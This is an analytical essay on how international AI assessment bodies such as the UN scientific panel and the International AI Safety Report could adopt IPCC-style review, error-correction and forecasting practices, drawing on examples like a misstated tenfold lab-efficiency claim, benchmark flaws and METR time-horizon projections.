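The paper describes a new way of running experiments in which chemicals react as they flow through a narrow channel. In the usual method, the laboratory sets the conditions, waits for the reaction to settle and then measures the product. Delgado-Licona's team kept changing the conditions and measured the product continuously. They then converted each reading into the result a settled reaction would have given. They tested the method on quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals.

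Abdulrahman Alsaiari, the paper's second author, also wrote a thesis on the method. *Intelligent Flow Chemistry* identifies limited data throughput as the problem he wanted to solve, and its abstract reports an improvement of more than an order of magnitude in "data acquisition efficiency". So the tenfold figure measures how quickly the laboratory collected data, as the body of the Preliminary Report correctly states.

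The summary's version has a second problem. Labcompare's *Study*, an article on a trade website, reports that the new system took a reading every half second and generated at least ten times as much data as self-driving laboratories that wait for reactions to settle. AI guided the experiments in both kinds of laboratory, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI speeds up chemistry. The gain seems to have come mainly from better chemical engineering.

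The UN Panel's members could reply that more data leads to faster discovery, and the researchers would probably agree. Their university reported in a press release that the laboratory found the best candidate materials on its first try after training (NC State, 2025), but this does not show how long another laboratory would have taken. Ten times as much data also need not make a search ten times as fast, since many of the extra readings may add little to the earlier ones.

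Other researchers have measured the speed of a search directly. *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* describes a robotic system that identified electrolytes for fast-charging batteries six times faster than random search. Random search is a weak baseline, but the comparison is clear.

### What a review editor would do

Suppose a reviewer had pointed out that the summary and the body gave different measures. A review editor would mark the comment as significant, because it concerned a number in the part of the report ministers are most likely to read. The editor would then ask the authors to quote the passage in Delgado-Licona's paper that supported the word "speed", and to state what the laboratory was ten times better than.

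The authors would have to find another source or change the sentence. They could write that one self-driving laboratory had collected at least ten times as much data as comparable laboratories. That would be accurate but no longer an example of what AI agents add, so the editor might suggest dropping it. The editor would also ask the authors to merge the two references, so that nobody mistook one paper for two. The editor would record the change and the reason for it, and the whole process might take an afternoon.

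The mistake is small, and none of the UN Panel's main conclusions depends on it, but there are others like it. The summary says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the body puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only and starting from 1940. The Panel also writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, but cites only a post by Google's chief executive. For a claim that AI tools have brought gains in schools where teachers were well prepared, it cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children laptops. A reader with no training in AI could have questioned all of these claims.

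### Giving editors power without long delays

The IPCC's full review process would be far too slow for either AI body. Two eight-week rounds of comments would take longer than the UN Panel's members spent on the whole Preliminary Report, not counting time for revisions. The AI bodies can have a shorter review with more authority if they limit what that authority covers.

An editor who could block an entire report would have too much power. One stubborn editor could make the UN Panel miss the Global Dialogue, and governments would soon fight over who got the job. The power to withhold approval from individual claims in the executive summary would be enough. If the authors could not satisfy the editor by the deadline, they would have to remove the claim from the summary, but they could keep it in the body with the editor's objection printed beside it. The report would still appear on time,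 and the chair could not overrule the editor on what went into the summary.

A cautious editor might delete warnings about serious risks because the evidence was thin. The editor should therefore check only whether each sentence matches its source and states the uncertainty accurately. An early warning would pass if the authors labeled it as an early warning. The authors could appeal to a second editor if they thought the first had gone beyond this role.

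The work would be manageable. The Preliminary Report's three-page executive summary has about ten statistics. Two editors could trace each to its source within a few days, while outside reviewers spent two or three weeks on the full draft. The Safety Report already sends a consolidated draft to outside reviewers, so it would mainly need to appoint editors and publish the comments.

### Reviewing short updates

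A thematic brief on a recent incident can't wait two or three weeks, but it still needs some review because the first accounts of an incident are often wrong. The UN Panel could recruit a pool of reviewers and check their conflicts of interest in advance. When the members drafted a brief, three reviewers from the pool, including one from outside AI research, would have five working days to comment. An editor would check the main claims and sign the brief. A company involved in the incident, as OpenAI was in the one behind the first brief, could correct facts but not request changes to the conclusions, and the UN Panel would publish the company's comments.

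Sometimes even five days will be too long. The members could then publish a brief marked as unreviewed and replace it with a reviewed version by a fixed date. Researchers do something similar with working papers. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the IPCC might respond to AI. It appeared in a series whose publisher warns readers that it does not review the papers. The journal version came out the following year, with more detail on how chatbots can misreport a source. Readers had the main argument early and knew that the publisher had not reviewed it. But journalists may quote a UN body's brief without the warning, so the label should be in the title.

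### Checking citations with AI

AI tools could take over some of the checking. They could look for broken links and repeated references, and compare each figure in the summary with the same figure in the body. They might well have flagged both the tenfold claim and the year 1945 within minutes. Judging whether a paper supports a sentence is harder, but a tool could still find the relevant passage for a person to check.

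That person still has to read the passage, because the tool may misreport it. A tool that approves a wrong citation could do more harm than no tool if the editor then doesn't check it. It would be safer to use AI only to raise doubts and leave all approval to people. The editors could log what the tool flagged and what they decided, and publish the log with the review comments.

The choice of tool raises a conflict of interest that the IPCC doesn't have. If an editor used an OpenAI model to check a passage about OpenAI, critics could easily object, even if the model had made no mistake. A confidential draft could also end up on the servers of a company it assesses. The AI bodies could avoid both problems by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, and they could first test it on reports with known errors.

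Critics will use AI as well. In one of Buck's scenarios, groups with a political agenda use AI to produce rival versions of an IPCC assessment from the same literature, sometimes while the review is still under way, and then accuse the IPCC of ignoring better work. In another, the public has turned against AI, and opponents use detection software to accuse the IPCC of letting machines write its reports. These are thought experiments, but an AI assessment could face either accusation sooner than the IPCC.

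Reviewers could also use chatbots to send in thousands of plausible comments with little effort. If an AI body answered every comment, as the IPCC does, these reviewers could exhaust its authors. The body could require each reviewer to identify the sentence in question and the source that contradicts it, and let the editors group comments that make the same point so that the authors answer it only once.

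## What should happen when an assessment contains an error?

Even careful reviewers miss mistakes, so an assessment body needs a way to correct a report after publication. In January 2010 the IPCC had to improvise its statement on the false date it had given for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers. Its leaders discussed a permanent procedure for correcting errors that May, according to IPCC (2010), and governments adopted one a year later. Neither AI body appears to have published a similar procedure, although both rely on sources that may be corrected within months.

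### How the IPCC corrects a report

IPCC (2011) sets out the error protocol, which doesn't restrict who may report an error. On its *Error Protocol* web page, the IPCC gives an email address and asks for the sender's name, organisation and country, and the page and line of the passage.

The protocol covers only errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Nobody can use it to introduce newer research or argue for a different interpretation. According to an IPCC fact sheet (IPCC, 2024), people may propose an extra source only if it bears directly on such an error.

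The IPCC's secretariat sends each claim of error to the current co-chairs of the working group responsible, who decide with the group's other elected leaders whether to act. If they all think no action is needed, the secretariat tells the sender and closes the case. Otherwise, the leaders consult the chapter's lead authors.

Support staff correct typing errors. For anything more serious, authors who accept that they made a mistake write an erratum (a published correction), and the working group's leaders approve it. Authors who dispute the alleged error must explain why in writing, and a small review group then examines the passage. If the group finds an error and can't agree on a correction with the authors, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. If that fails, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", which tells readers about the dispute and leaves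 it for a later assessment. The IPCC posts all errata on its website.

An erratum to a Summary for Policymakers also needs governments' approval, because they approved the original wording. In March 2024 the IPCC's secretary, Mokssit (2024), wrote to governments about deleting "including" from the phrase "civil society, including businesses" in the summary of the 2023 synthesis volume. With that word, the summary listed businesses, youth and Indigenous Peoples as parts of civil society, and a reader had objected that Indigenous Peoples are not part of it. The IPCC's chair had decided that this was more than a typing error, and his predecessor had helped to draft the correction. Governments had 15 days to object. The correction appeared in the IPCC's *Errata in Climate Change 2023* (2024) five weeks after the letter.

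This was a lot of work for one word, but the deletion changed the meaning, and no government could complain that scientists had altered an agreed text without asking. The IPCC can also move faster. In May 2022 it wanted to correct another summary before printing it, so Mokssit (2022) asked governments to let its Executive Committee approve the changes on their behalf. The proposed errata were dated 11 May, and governments had until 20 May to object.

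Disputed claims take much longer. The IPCC has two months to appoint the review group and two more to appoint the independent experts, and each body then has two months to report, for a total of eight months. The IPCC's leaders have no deadline for their first decision on whether to act. They log claims in an internal system, so outsiders can't see which ones they rejected or why. These weaknesses may last, because the error protocol is not among the 12 topics the leaders prioritized in this year's review of procedures (IPCC, 2026).

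The IPCC does use the protocol. Its web page *Errata & Citations* lists corrections to every volume of the latest full assessment, with the newest correction dated October 2025. The IPCC's *Errata* (2022) for the Working Group I volume lists errors ranging from misspelt names to mistakes that reversed a sentence's meaning. One chapter twice omitted the word "not", and a table gave 120 instead of 210, a swap of digits like the one that had once turned 2350 into 2035. The IPCC caught most of these errors before the final version went online.

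### A dispute about hurricanes

The protocol relies on telling errors from differences of interpretation, and people can also disagree about which is which. In 2021 the Working Group I summary stated that the proportion of tropical cyclones (which include hurricanes and typhoons) that were major, meaning Category 3 to 5, had likely increased worldwide over the last four decades. The IPCC repeated this in the summary of its 2023 synthesis report. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist who supports the IPCC but often criticises its work on disasters, called the claim a serious error.

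In *Misinformation in the IPCC*, Pielke pointed out that the summary referred to cyclone "occurrence" while the underlying chapter referred to "instances". A footnote in the chapter defined an instance as a single estimate of a storm's strength, which researchers make for every six hours of the storm's life. The chapter's source, a 2020 paper by Kossin and colleagues, used about 225,000 such estimates from about 4,000 storms. A storm that stays at Category 3 for three days therefore counts as 12 major instances, while one that stays there for a day counts as four. The share of major instances could rise because strong storms lasted longer, even if no more storms became strong.

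Pielke added that Kossin's team had later published a large correction, after which the trend was statistically significant in only two ocean regions. He also wrote, in *A Tip from an IPCC Insider*, that the second draft of the IPCC chapter called the significance of the increase "marginal", but the version for governments dropped that word and called the increase likely. If he is right, the stronger wording appeared after the last round of expert review.

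Some writers defend the IPCC on this point. *Pielke Jr and the Misrepresentation of AR6* (2025), a post on a personal blog, calculates that the share of storms reaching Category 3 also rose, from 44 per cent in 1980 to 56 per cent in 2017, so the change of word made little difference. A commenter on one of Pielke's posts noted that Kossin's main claim had always been about the whole world, not each region. A contributor to RealClimate lists the proportion of hurricanes that reach high intensity among the trends confirmed by observations.

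Pielke is right about the word "occurrence", though. It suggests a count of storms, which Kossin's team did not make, and a similar trend in other data doesn't make the word an accurate summary of their paper. The IPCC could fix this by restoring "instances" and the footnote.

Pielke's other main objection is weaker. The synthesis summary also states that evidence of human influence on extremes, including tropical cyclones, has strengthened since the previous assessment. Pielke quoted the chapter's "low confidence" in most long-term trends in the frequency and intensity of cyclones. The blog post replies that the same chapter found stronger evidence in other measures, such as how fast storms travel and where they peak. Experts can reasonably disagree about how to summarize this mixed evidence, and the protocol excludes such disagreements.

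No public reply from the IPCC to Pielke's criticism has come to light, and he does not mention submitting it under the protocol in either post. Before publication, the IPCC changed the disputed sentence only by adding "very likely" to a clause about where storms peak. Pielke was still calling the claim a major error in *IPCC at the Crossroads* (The Honest Broker, February 2025).

Pielke may have had little faith in the protocol by then. In 2012 the IPCC had asked him for a specific statement of some other errors he alleged, and he called its eventual response "laughable" (Pielke, 2012). Critics can at least get a complaint into the process. Curry (2011), in *IPCC's new protocol for addressing possible errors*, reports that when an outsider, Nic Lewis, wrote to some IPCC authors, one of them passed his letter to the co-chairs to handle under the new rules.

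The protocol gives almost no recourse to a critic who thinks the authors chose their sources selectively. Pielke complains that Working Group I cited one study that found rising hurricane damage in the United States, after adjusting for growth in wealth, and left out eight that did not. Such an omission could mislead readers more than a wrong digit, but he can't use the protocol to propose the missing studies unless he shows an error of fact. The AI bodies could send such complaints to the next edition's authors and publish their answers.

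### What the AI bodies do now

There is no known erratum to either AI report, and neither body appears to publish a version history. The 2026 Safety Report gives an email address for its secretariat, which readers can use to report mistakes. As chair, Bengio is answerable for any error, but his role does not determine who investigates it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI provides no corrections notice or contact beside the downloads of its executive summary and full report. When the panel updates its findings, readers will need to know whether a changed sentence corrects a mistake or reflects new research.

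A badly worded notice can also mislead people. DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a web page from the British science and technology department, is marked "withdrawn" only because the report has moved to its own website. Anyone who saw that word in a search result might think the government had retracted the findings. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report was clearer in its press release for the 2026 edition, which ends with a note that the release was updated to add a link and a quotation. Changes to the report itself should be explained at least as clearly.

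### When the source was wrong

An assessment can quote a source accurately and still be wrong because the source is wrong. The IPCC's 2022 errata correct one such error. A table had listed 4.48 degrees as the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in one climate model, a figure from a 2020 paper that contained a technical error. The IPCC replaced it with 4.75 after other scientists published the right number in 2022. Read strictly, the IPCC's protocol forbids this correction because the right number was published after the report, but the IPCC sensibly made it anyway.

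The AI bodies will need that flexibility often. The evaluator METR estimates AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR reported that a fix had cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The 2026 Safety Report had come out the month before, too early to reflect the change.

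In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of its FrontierMath test. The update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all the test's problems. The UN Panel's report came out less than three weeks later, but its chart of scores stops in the spring, so its top score of 88 per cent probably comes from the uncorrected test. The improvement the Panel reported was almost certainly real, but readers can't compare the report's scores with later ones without knowing which version each model took.

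The flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, are harder to correct for. In February 2026, OpenAI announced the results of an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all ones that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of those 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit therefore established flaws in about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A hurried author might apply the 59.4 per cent to the whole benchmark and conclude that most of it was broken.

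Flawed tests make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes them look better. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out, so an assessor can't correct an old score by a fixed amount. An assessment that used such scores should attach a warning to them. OpenAI's own models compete on the test, so its audit also needed an outside opinion. Epoch AI gave one that September, when it rated the benchmark "Flawed".

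Sometimes a whole study turns out to be unreliable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more new materials when they used an AI tool. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn.

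The first full Safety Report came out between those two dates, so its writers could have cited the study in good faith. Nobody appears to have published a check of either AI report's references for withdrawn studies, and it is unclear whether either report cited this one. Such a check would take little effort. If it found a withdrawn study, the editor would have to decide whether the remaining sources still supported the sentence that cited it, and withdraw the sentence if they did not.

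### One number in three documents

In its January 2026 table, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 320 minutes. If an assessment had used that figure and the March fix had then cut it by the full 20 per cent, the new figure would be 0.8 × 320 = 256 minutes. The actual cut for this model may have been smaller.

The same table gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier, a time horizon of 60 minutes. If the correction didn't change that figure, the ratio between the two models' time horizons would fall from 5.3 to 4.3, and the doubling time implied by these two points would rise from 3.7 to 4.3 months. The invented sentences below show how the change would spread.

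| Document | Original sentence | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes, more than five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. | Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 256 minutes, more than four times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. |
| Executive summary | A leading model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about five hours. | A leading model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about four hours. |
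| Press release | The length of task that AI can complete is doubling in less than four months. | The length of task that AI can complete is doubling in just over four months. |

An editor who searched for "320" would find only the sentence in the chapter. The claim in the press release is the hardest to trace, because it was calculated from two figures and mentions neither. So authors should record which sentences, charts and translations depend on each important number as they write. Some sentences would need no change, such as one stating that time horizons had grown quickly in 2025.

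### A procedure for AI assessments

The IPCC classifies errors mainly by where they appear and whether the authors admit them. Possible harm to readers is a better basis for classifying errors in a report that ministers may use within days.

| Class | Example | Deadline | Notice to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A repeated reference or misspelt name | The next monthly update | An entry in a public list |
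| Substantive | A wrong number in the body that leaves the main findings intact | Ten working days | An entry in the list, and a note beside the corrected passage |
| Serious | A wrong claim in the executive summary, or any error that changes a main finding | A warning within two working days and a decision within ten | All of the above, plus a notice on the download page, an email to governments and a corrected press release |

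The time limit for a correction would start when somebody reported an error or when the publisher of a source corrected that source. The UN Panel's tenfold claim about self-driving laboratories is a small mistake, but it would count as serious under these rules because it is in the executive summary. The Panel would have to correct it in six languages. The IPCC already publishes separate errata for translations of some of its summaries.

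One named person who did not write the report should decide whether to correct it. A review editor who had already checked the executive summary would be a good choice. The authors and the chair would give their views within the deadline but could not block a correction. If they still disagreed, the editor would publish the correction with their objection beside it, which would take days instead of the IPCC's eight months. If the editor rejected a reported error, the editor would publish a short explanation, and the person who reported it could appeal once to a second editor.

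The secretariat should also correct the report itself. In July 2022 the IPCC listed an error in an infographic about tropical cyclones, which gave 30 per cent instead of 20, but did not change the published volume. Anyone who opened only the volume would have seen the wrong figure. Each corrected file should carry a new version number and date, and the old one should stay available so that people can check what a minister quoted. The two AI bodies should alert each other to errors, because they share sources and several people.

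A result that was correct at the time of writing does not become an error when a newer model beats it. The new result belongs in a Key Update, a thematic brief or the next edition. If the AI bodies issued an erratum every time a test score rose, readers would soon stop noticing the important ones.

### Do errata help hostile critics?

Publishing every correction is honest, but it gives an assessment body's opponents a number to use against it. They can count the corrections and announce that the experts made hundreds of mistakes, without mentioning that most were typing errors. A body that corrected nothing would avoid this particular attack.

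Opponents look for serious mistakes whether or not an assessment admits them, and they gain more from one they expose themselves. A mistake also does more damage if it has stood uncorrected for years, as the glacier date had. The IPCC has since corrected every volume of its latest assessment without anything like the uproar of 2010. That is encouraging but weak evidence for admitting errors promptly, because those errors may all have been less embarrassing. The surveys from 2010 also can't show whether a prompt admission would have preserved more trust.

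The AI bodies can make it harder to mislead people with a count of errors by publishing separate totals for each class of error and for the claims of error they rejected. Some critics will still quote the largest number, but others may be more reasonable. Pielke, who has attacked the IPCC for years, wrote that scientific integrity is "not about being perfect, but self-correction", so he would find it hard to condemn a body for correcting itself.

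Governments may object, with better reason, that they can't negotiate over a text that keeps changing. Publishing minor corrections monthly would partly address this. The UN Panel could also hold minor corrections back in the weeks before a Global Dialogue, so that delegates arrive with the same version. It should still publish serious corrections during those weeks, because a delegate who had already quoted a false claim in Geneva or New York would have good reason to ask when the Panel learned of the error.

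## Should an assessment give dates for future AI capabilities?

The AI bodies should give dates for future capabilities, but only if they state the assumptions and odds for each date. Governments need these forecasts because a law on advanced AI can easily take two years to draft, pass and bring into force, and ministers want to know what AI systems will be able to do by then. The assumptions and odds are needed because nobody can fully check a forecast until its date arrives, whereas an editor can correct a wrong measurement within days.

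### Why dates are risky

A date is easy to quote without its conditions. The IPCC's 2035 glacier date spread partly because it was easier to repeat than to check. METR's March 2025 study of task length was similarly misread. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many readers took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, although it contained little evidence about such AI. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, partly blamed METR, whose blog and tweets left out the careful qualifications in its technical paper. By April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors were studying METR's chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or tapering off.

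Giving a date also makes a forecast easy to check. That is the main reason to give one, because a claim that AI will "improve quickly" can hardly be proved wrong. But a date also tells opponents when to check for a failure. Climate projections often run for decades, whereas an AI forecast may come due while its authors are still in their posts. The UN Panel's future is up for decision in 2027, and a government that wanted to close the Panel could cite a forecast that had just failed as a reason to do so.

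A date that is too late can do more harm than one that is too early. If ministers prepare for 2030 and the capability arrives in 2028, they have two years less to prepare than they planned.

### Predictions, projections, odds and scenarios

A prediction is an unconditional claim that something will happen, for example that AI will complete a month-long software project by May 2027. A conditional projection is a claim that it will happen if something else holds, such as companies continuing to invest at the present rate. A scenario describes one way events could unfold. It helps people plan, and its author need not think it likely.

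In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she published that January about METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task AI can complete. The forecast was a probability distribution, which spreads the odds over many possible outcomes. Her middle estimate for the best model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

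If May 2027 passes without the software project, the prediction was wrong, but the conditional projection was wrong only if companies kept investing. It is fairest to judge Cotra's odds alongside her other forecasts, since two outcomes in five should fall outside her range. Nobody can prove a scenario wrong unless its author said how likely it was. Hurried readers may treat all of these as predictions, so authors need to make the difference clear in the sentence that gives the date.

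### What the AI bodies have forecast

The 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues mostly uses conditional projections and scenarios. It projects that, if the trend continues, AI systems will complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, with an 80 per cent success rate. Bengio and colleagues warn that 80 per cent is probably too low for many professional uses, and that the test tasks lack complications such as incomplete information.

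Bengio's team also present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD. If progress stalls, AI will do tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human help. If it slows, AI will be a useful assistant. If it continues, AI will do many professional tasks that take people a month, and if it accelerates, AI will match or surpass people at cognitive work. They call all four plausible and see "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. A minister can use these scenarios to test a plan, but they cover so many outcomes that almost nothing could prove them wrong. Without odds, they also don't help the minister decide how much to spend preparing for each.

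Elsewhere the writers report odds from a pilot study, which asked people how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent, and generalists with good forecasting records gave 8 per cent.

Even a careful projection can confuse readers if it lacks a starting date. The Safety Report's chapter on 2030 puts possible growth in the computing power used to train the largest models at 125-fold in its summary and about 3,000-fold in its main text. At the chapter's figure for recent growth, fivefold a year, computing power would grow 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five. The two projections therefore probably cover different periods, but the chapter does not explain the difference.

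The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is less specific, giving neither a success rate nor a date for its projection. Its members cite a study in which the length of "certain software tasks" that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. They write that if this continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

### From twelve hours to a working month

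Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the Safety Report. The UN Panel also cites METR, so a flaw in METR's test could affect both assessments.

METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has an AI agent try each task six times. It fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

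METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. If time horizons keep doubling at a fixed rate, the wait for a longer one is

months = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ 12 hours).

A 40-hour working week is 3.3 times as long as 12 hours, which takes 1.7 doublings. A working month of 167 hours takes 3.8.

| Length of task | If the time horizon doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
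|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 7 months (September 2026) | 12 months (February 2027) |
| 167 hours | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (spring 2028) |

The UN Panel's "soon" could therefore mean anything from two months to nearly two years after its July 2026 report. For a government whose law will take two years, the choice of doubling time determines whether AI is projected to complete month-long tasks before the law is in place.

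These dates look more precise than they are. Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The time horizon would have reached 167 hours in July 2026 if it started at 66 hours and doubled every four months, but would not reach 167 hours until around the end of 2028 if it started at 5.3 hours and doubled every seven months.

METR has warned since May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the tasks it was then using, and both targets in the table are well above that. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, had more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but only to 31 out of 228. People's times for the longest tasks are also more often guessed than measured. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' time horizons by about 30 per cent, but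 it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. A 30 per cent cut would delay every date in the table by two to four months. METR's March fix had already lowered some recent figures, which is another reason to treat the starting point as provisional.

The doubling time also depends on the test. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easier range may therefore exaggerate how fast time horizons will grow.

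Software is also one of the things AI does best. According to METR (2026), time horizons for tasks that involve looking at and using a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both grew at the same rate, AI would reach any given task length on a screen roughly two to four years later than in software.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports a new round of METR's measurements. The new round adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where a task required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The longer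 tasks should make dates like those in the table easier to check. But a result on the new tasks will fairly test a projection from the old ones only if METR also measures the older models on the new tasks.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Cotra published her forecast on 14 January 2026. By 5 March she thought it much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours only two and a half months after its predecessor reached about five. She had expected the best time horizon to take most of the year to grow that much. Her forecast had not failed, since 12 hours was still below her range and ten months of the year remained.

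The Safety Report includes another example from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from specialists and experienced forecasters. Its experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would score 75 per cent by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test. The UN Panel reported a top score of 88 per cent in 2026. The forecast and the reported score may not cover the same problems, and one early result can't show that the experts are bad forecasters. Still, a score above 75 per cent about four years before 2030 suggests that they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

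The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group in Berkeley, published in 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and surpasses people during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since changed their forecasts several times. At the start of 2026 Kokotajlo put the arrival of an "automated coder" in late 2029. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it. By April he had moved his middle estimate to mid-2028, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains.

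Part of that change came from new data and part from a lower standard. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80 per cent success rate. He cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, the cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, later conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

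Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast again in November, after METR reported on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the revised forecast, estimates that AI raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such an increase was below 4 per cent under even the forecasters' boldest model.

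They now expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, unless people deliberately slow development. This is a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. They warn that they wrote the post quickly and it may contain modelling errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of such AI in 2027 below half.

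Publishing these revisions was good practice, and few forecasters are this open about their mistakes. But an annual assessment that adopted the late-2029 date in January would have been outdated by April.

### Forecasts that may be too fast

Other evidence suggests that forecasters who rely on METR's chart expect too much too soon. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart is almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace workers. He points out that METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, that few penalize mistakes, and that none requires dealing with other agents. METR itself lists these as differences between its tasks and real work.

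OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October AI agents completed 46 per cent of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50 per cent time horizon on this work was therefore probably about three hours. If the best models' time horizon on METR's tasks had doubled every four months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached 48 hours by October, 16 times as long. That gap is four doublings, or 16 months at that rate. If it stayed constant, AI would reach each length of task in real research 16 months after it did on METR's tasks.

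Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is widening. He reports that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. But the agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. The rate also varies by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for some kinds of programming. All these figures are OpenAI's own estimates and need outside checking.

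Forecasters can underestimate AI's progress on mathematics and well-defined software tasks while overestimating how soon it will manage a messy project. A single date for "AI doing research" would hide that difference.

### The cost of caution

An assessment body that responds to the glacier affair by giving no dates, or only late ones, risks being too cautious, as Jackson and colleagues think the IPCC has been about the pace of climate change. Experts who write by consensus have reasons to lean toward caution, since they can usually agree on a mild claim more easily than on an alarming one, and a false alarm may bring more ridicule than a warning that proves too weak.

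The Safety Report's projection may illustrate the risk of relying on a single trend. It used only a seven-month doubling time, although *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the source of that figure, had noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. Starting from 30-minute tasks at an 80 per cent success rate in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives 40-hour tasks around October 2029, while a four-month doubling time gives them around March 2028. The faster trend was not certain to continue, but a minister who saw only the later date would not have known that the source allowed for an earlier one.

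Vague timing also protects authors from being proved wrong and makes it harder for readers to judge their accuracy. If the UN Panel writes that AI will "soon" complete week-long projects, its members can claim they were right whether that happens in 2027 or 2029. The 2026 Safety Report does check the previous edition against events, but it describes them only as "largely" consistent with that edition's rapid trajectories and doesn't compare projected figures with actual results.

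### How to publish a forecast

An AI assessment could include a short register of outside forecasts, separate from its own findings. An invented entry might read: "Jane Smith, an independent forecaster, gives a 60 per cent chance that by 31 December 2027 METR will have measured a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 167 hours for a public model on its November 2026 tasks, unless governments or leading companies halt training for more than three months." This wording is specific enough that anyone can tell later whether Smith was right.

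A scorer could then use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Smith's 60 per cent forecast would score (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happened and 0.6² = 0.36 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always said 50 per cent would always score 0.25. One score means little, but after 20 or 30 forecasts governments could see whose forecasts deserved attention. Each new edition should publish the scores, and somebody other than the forecasters should calculate them.

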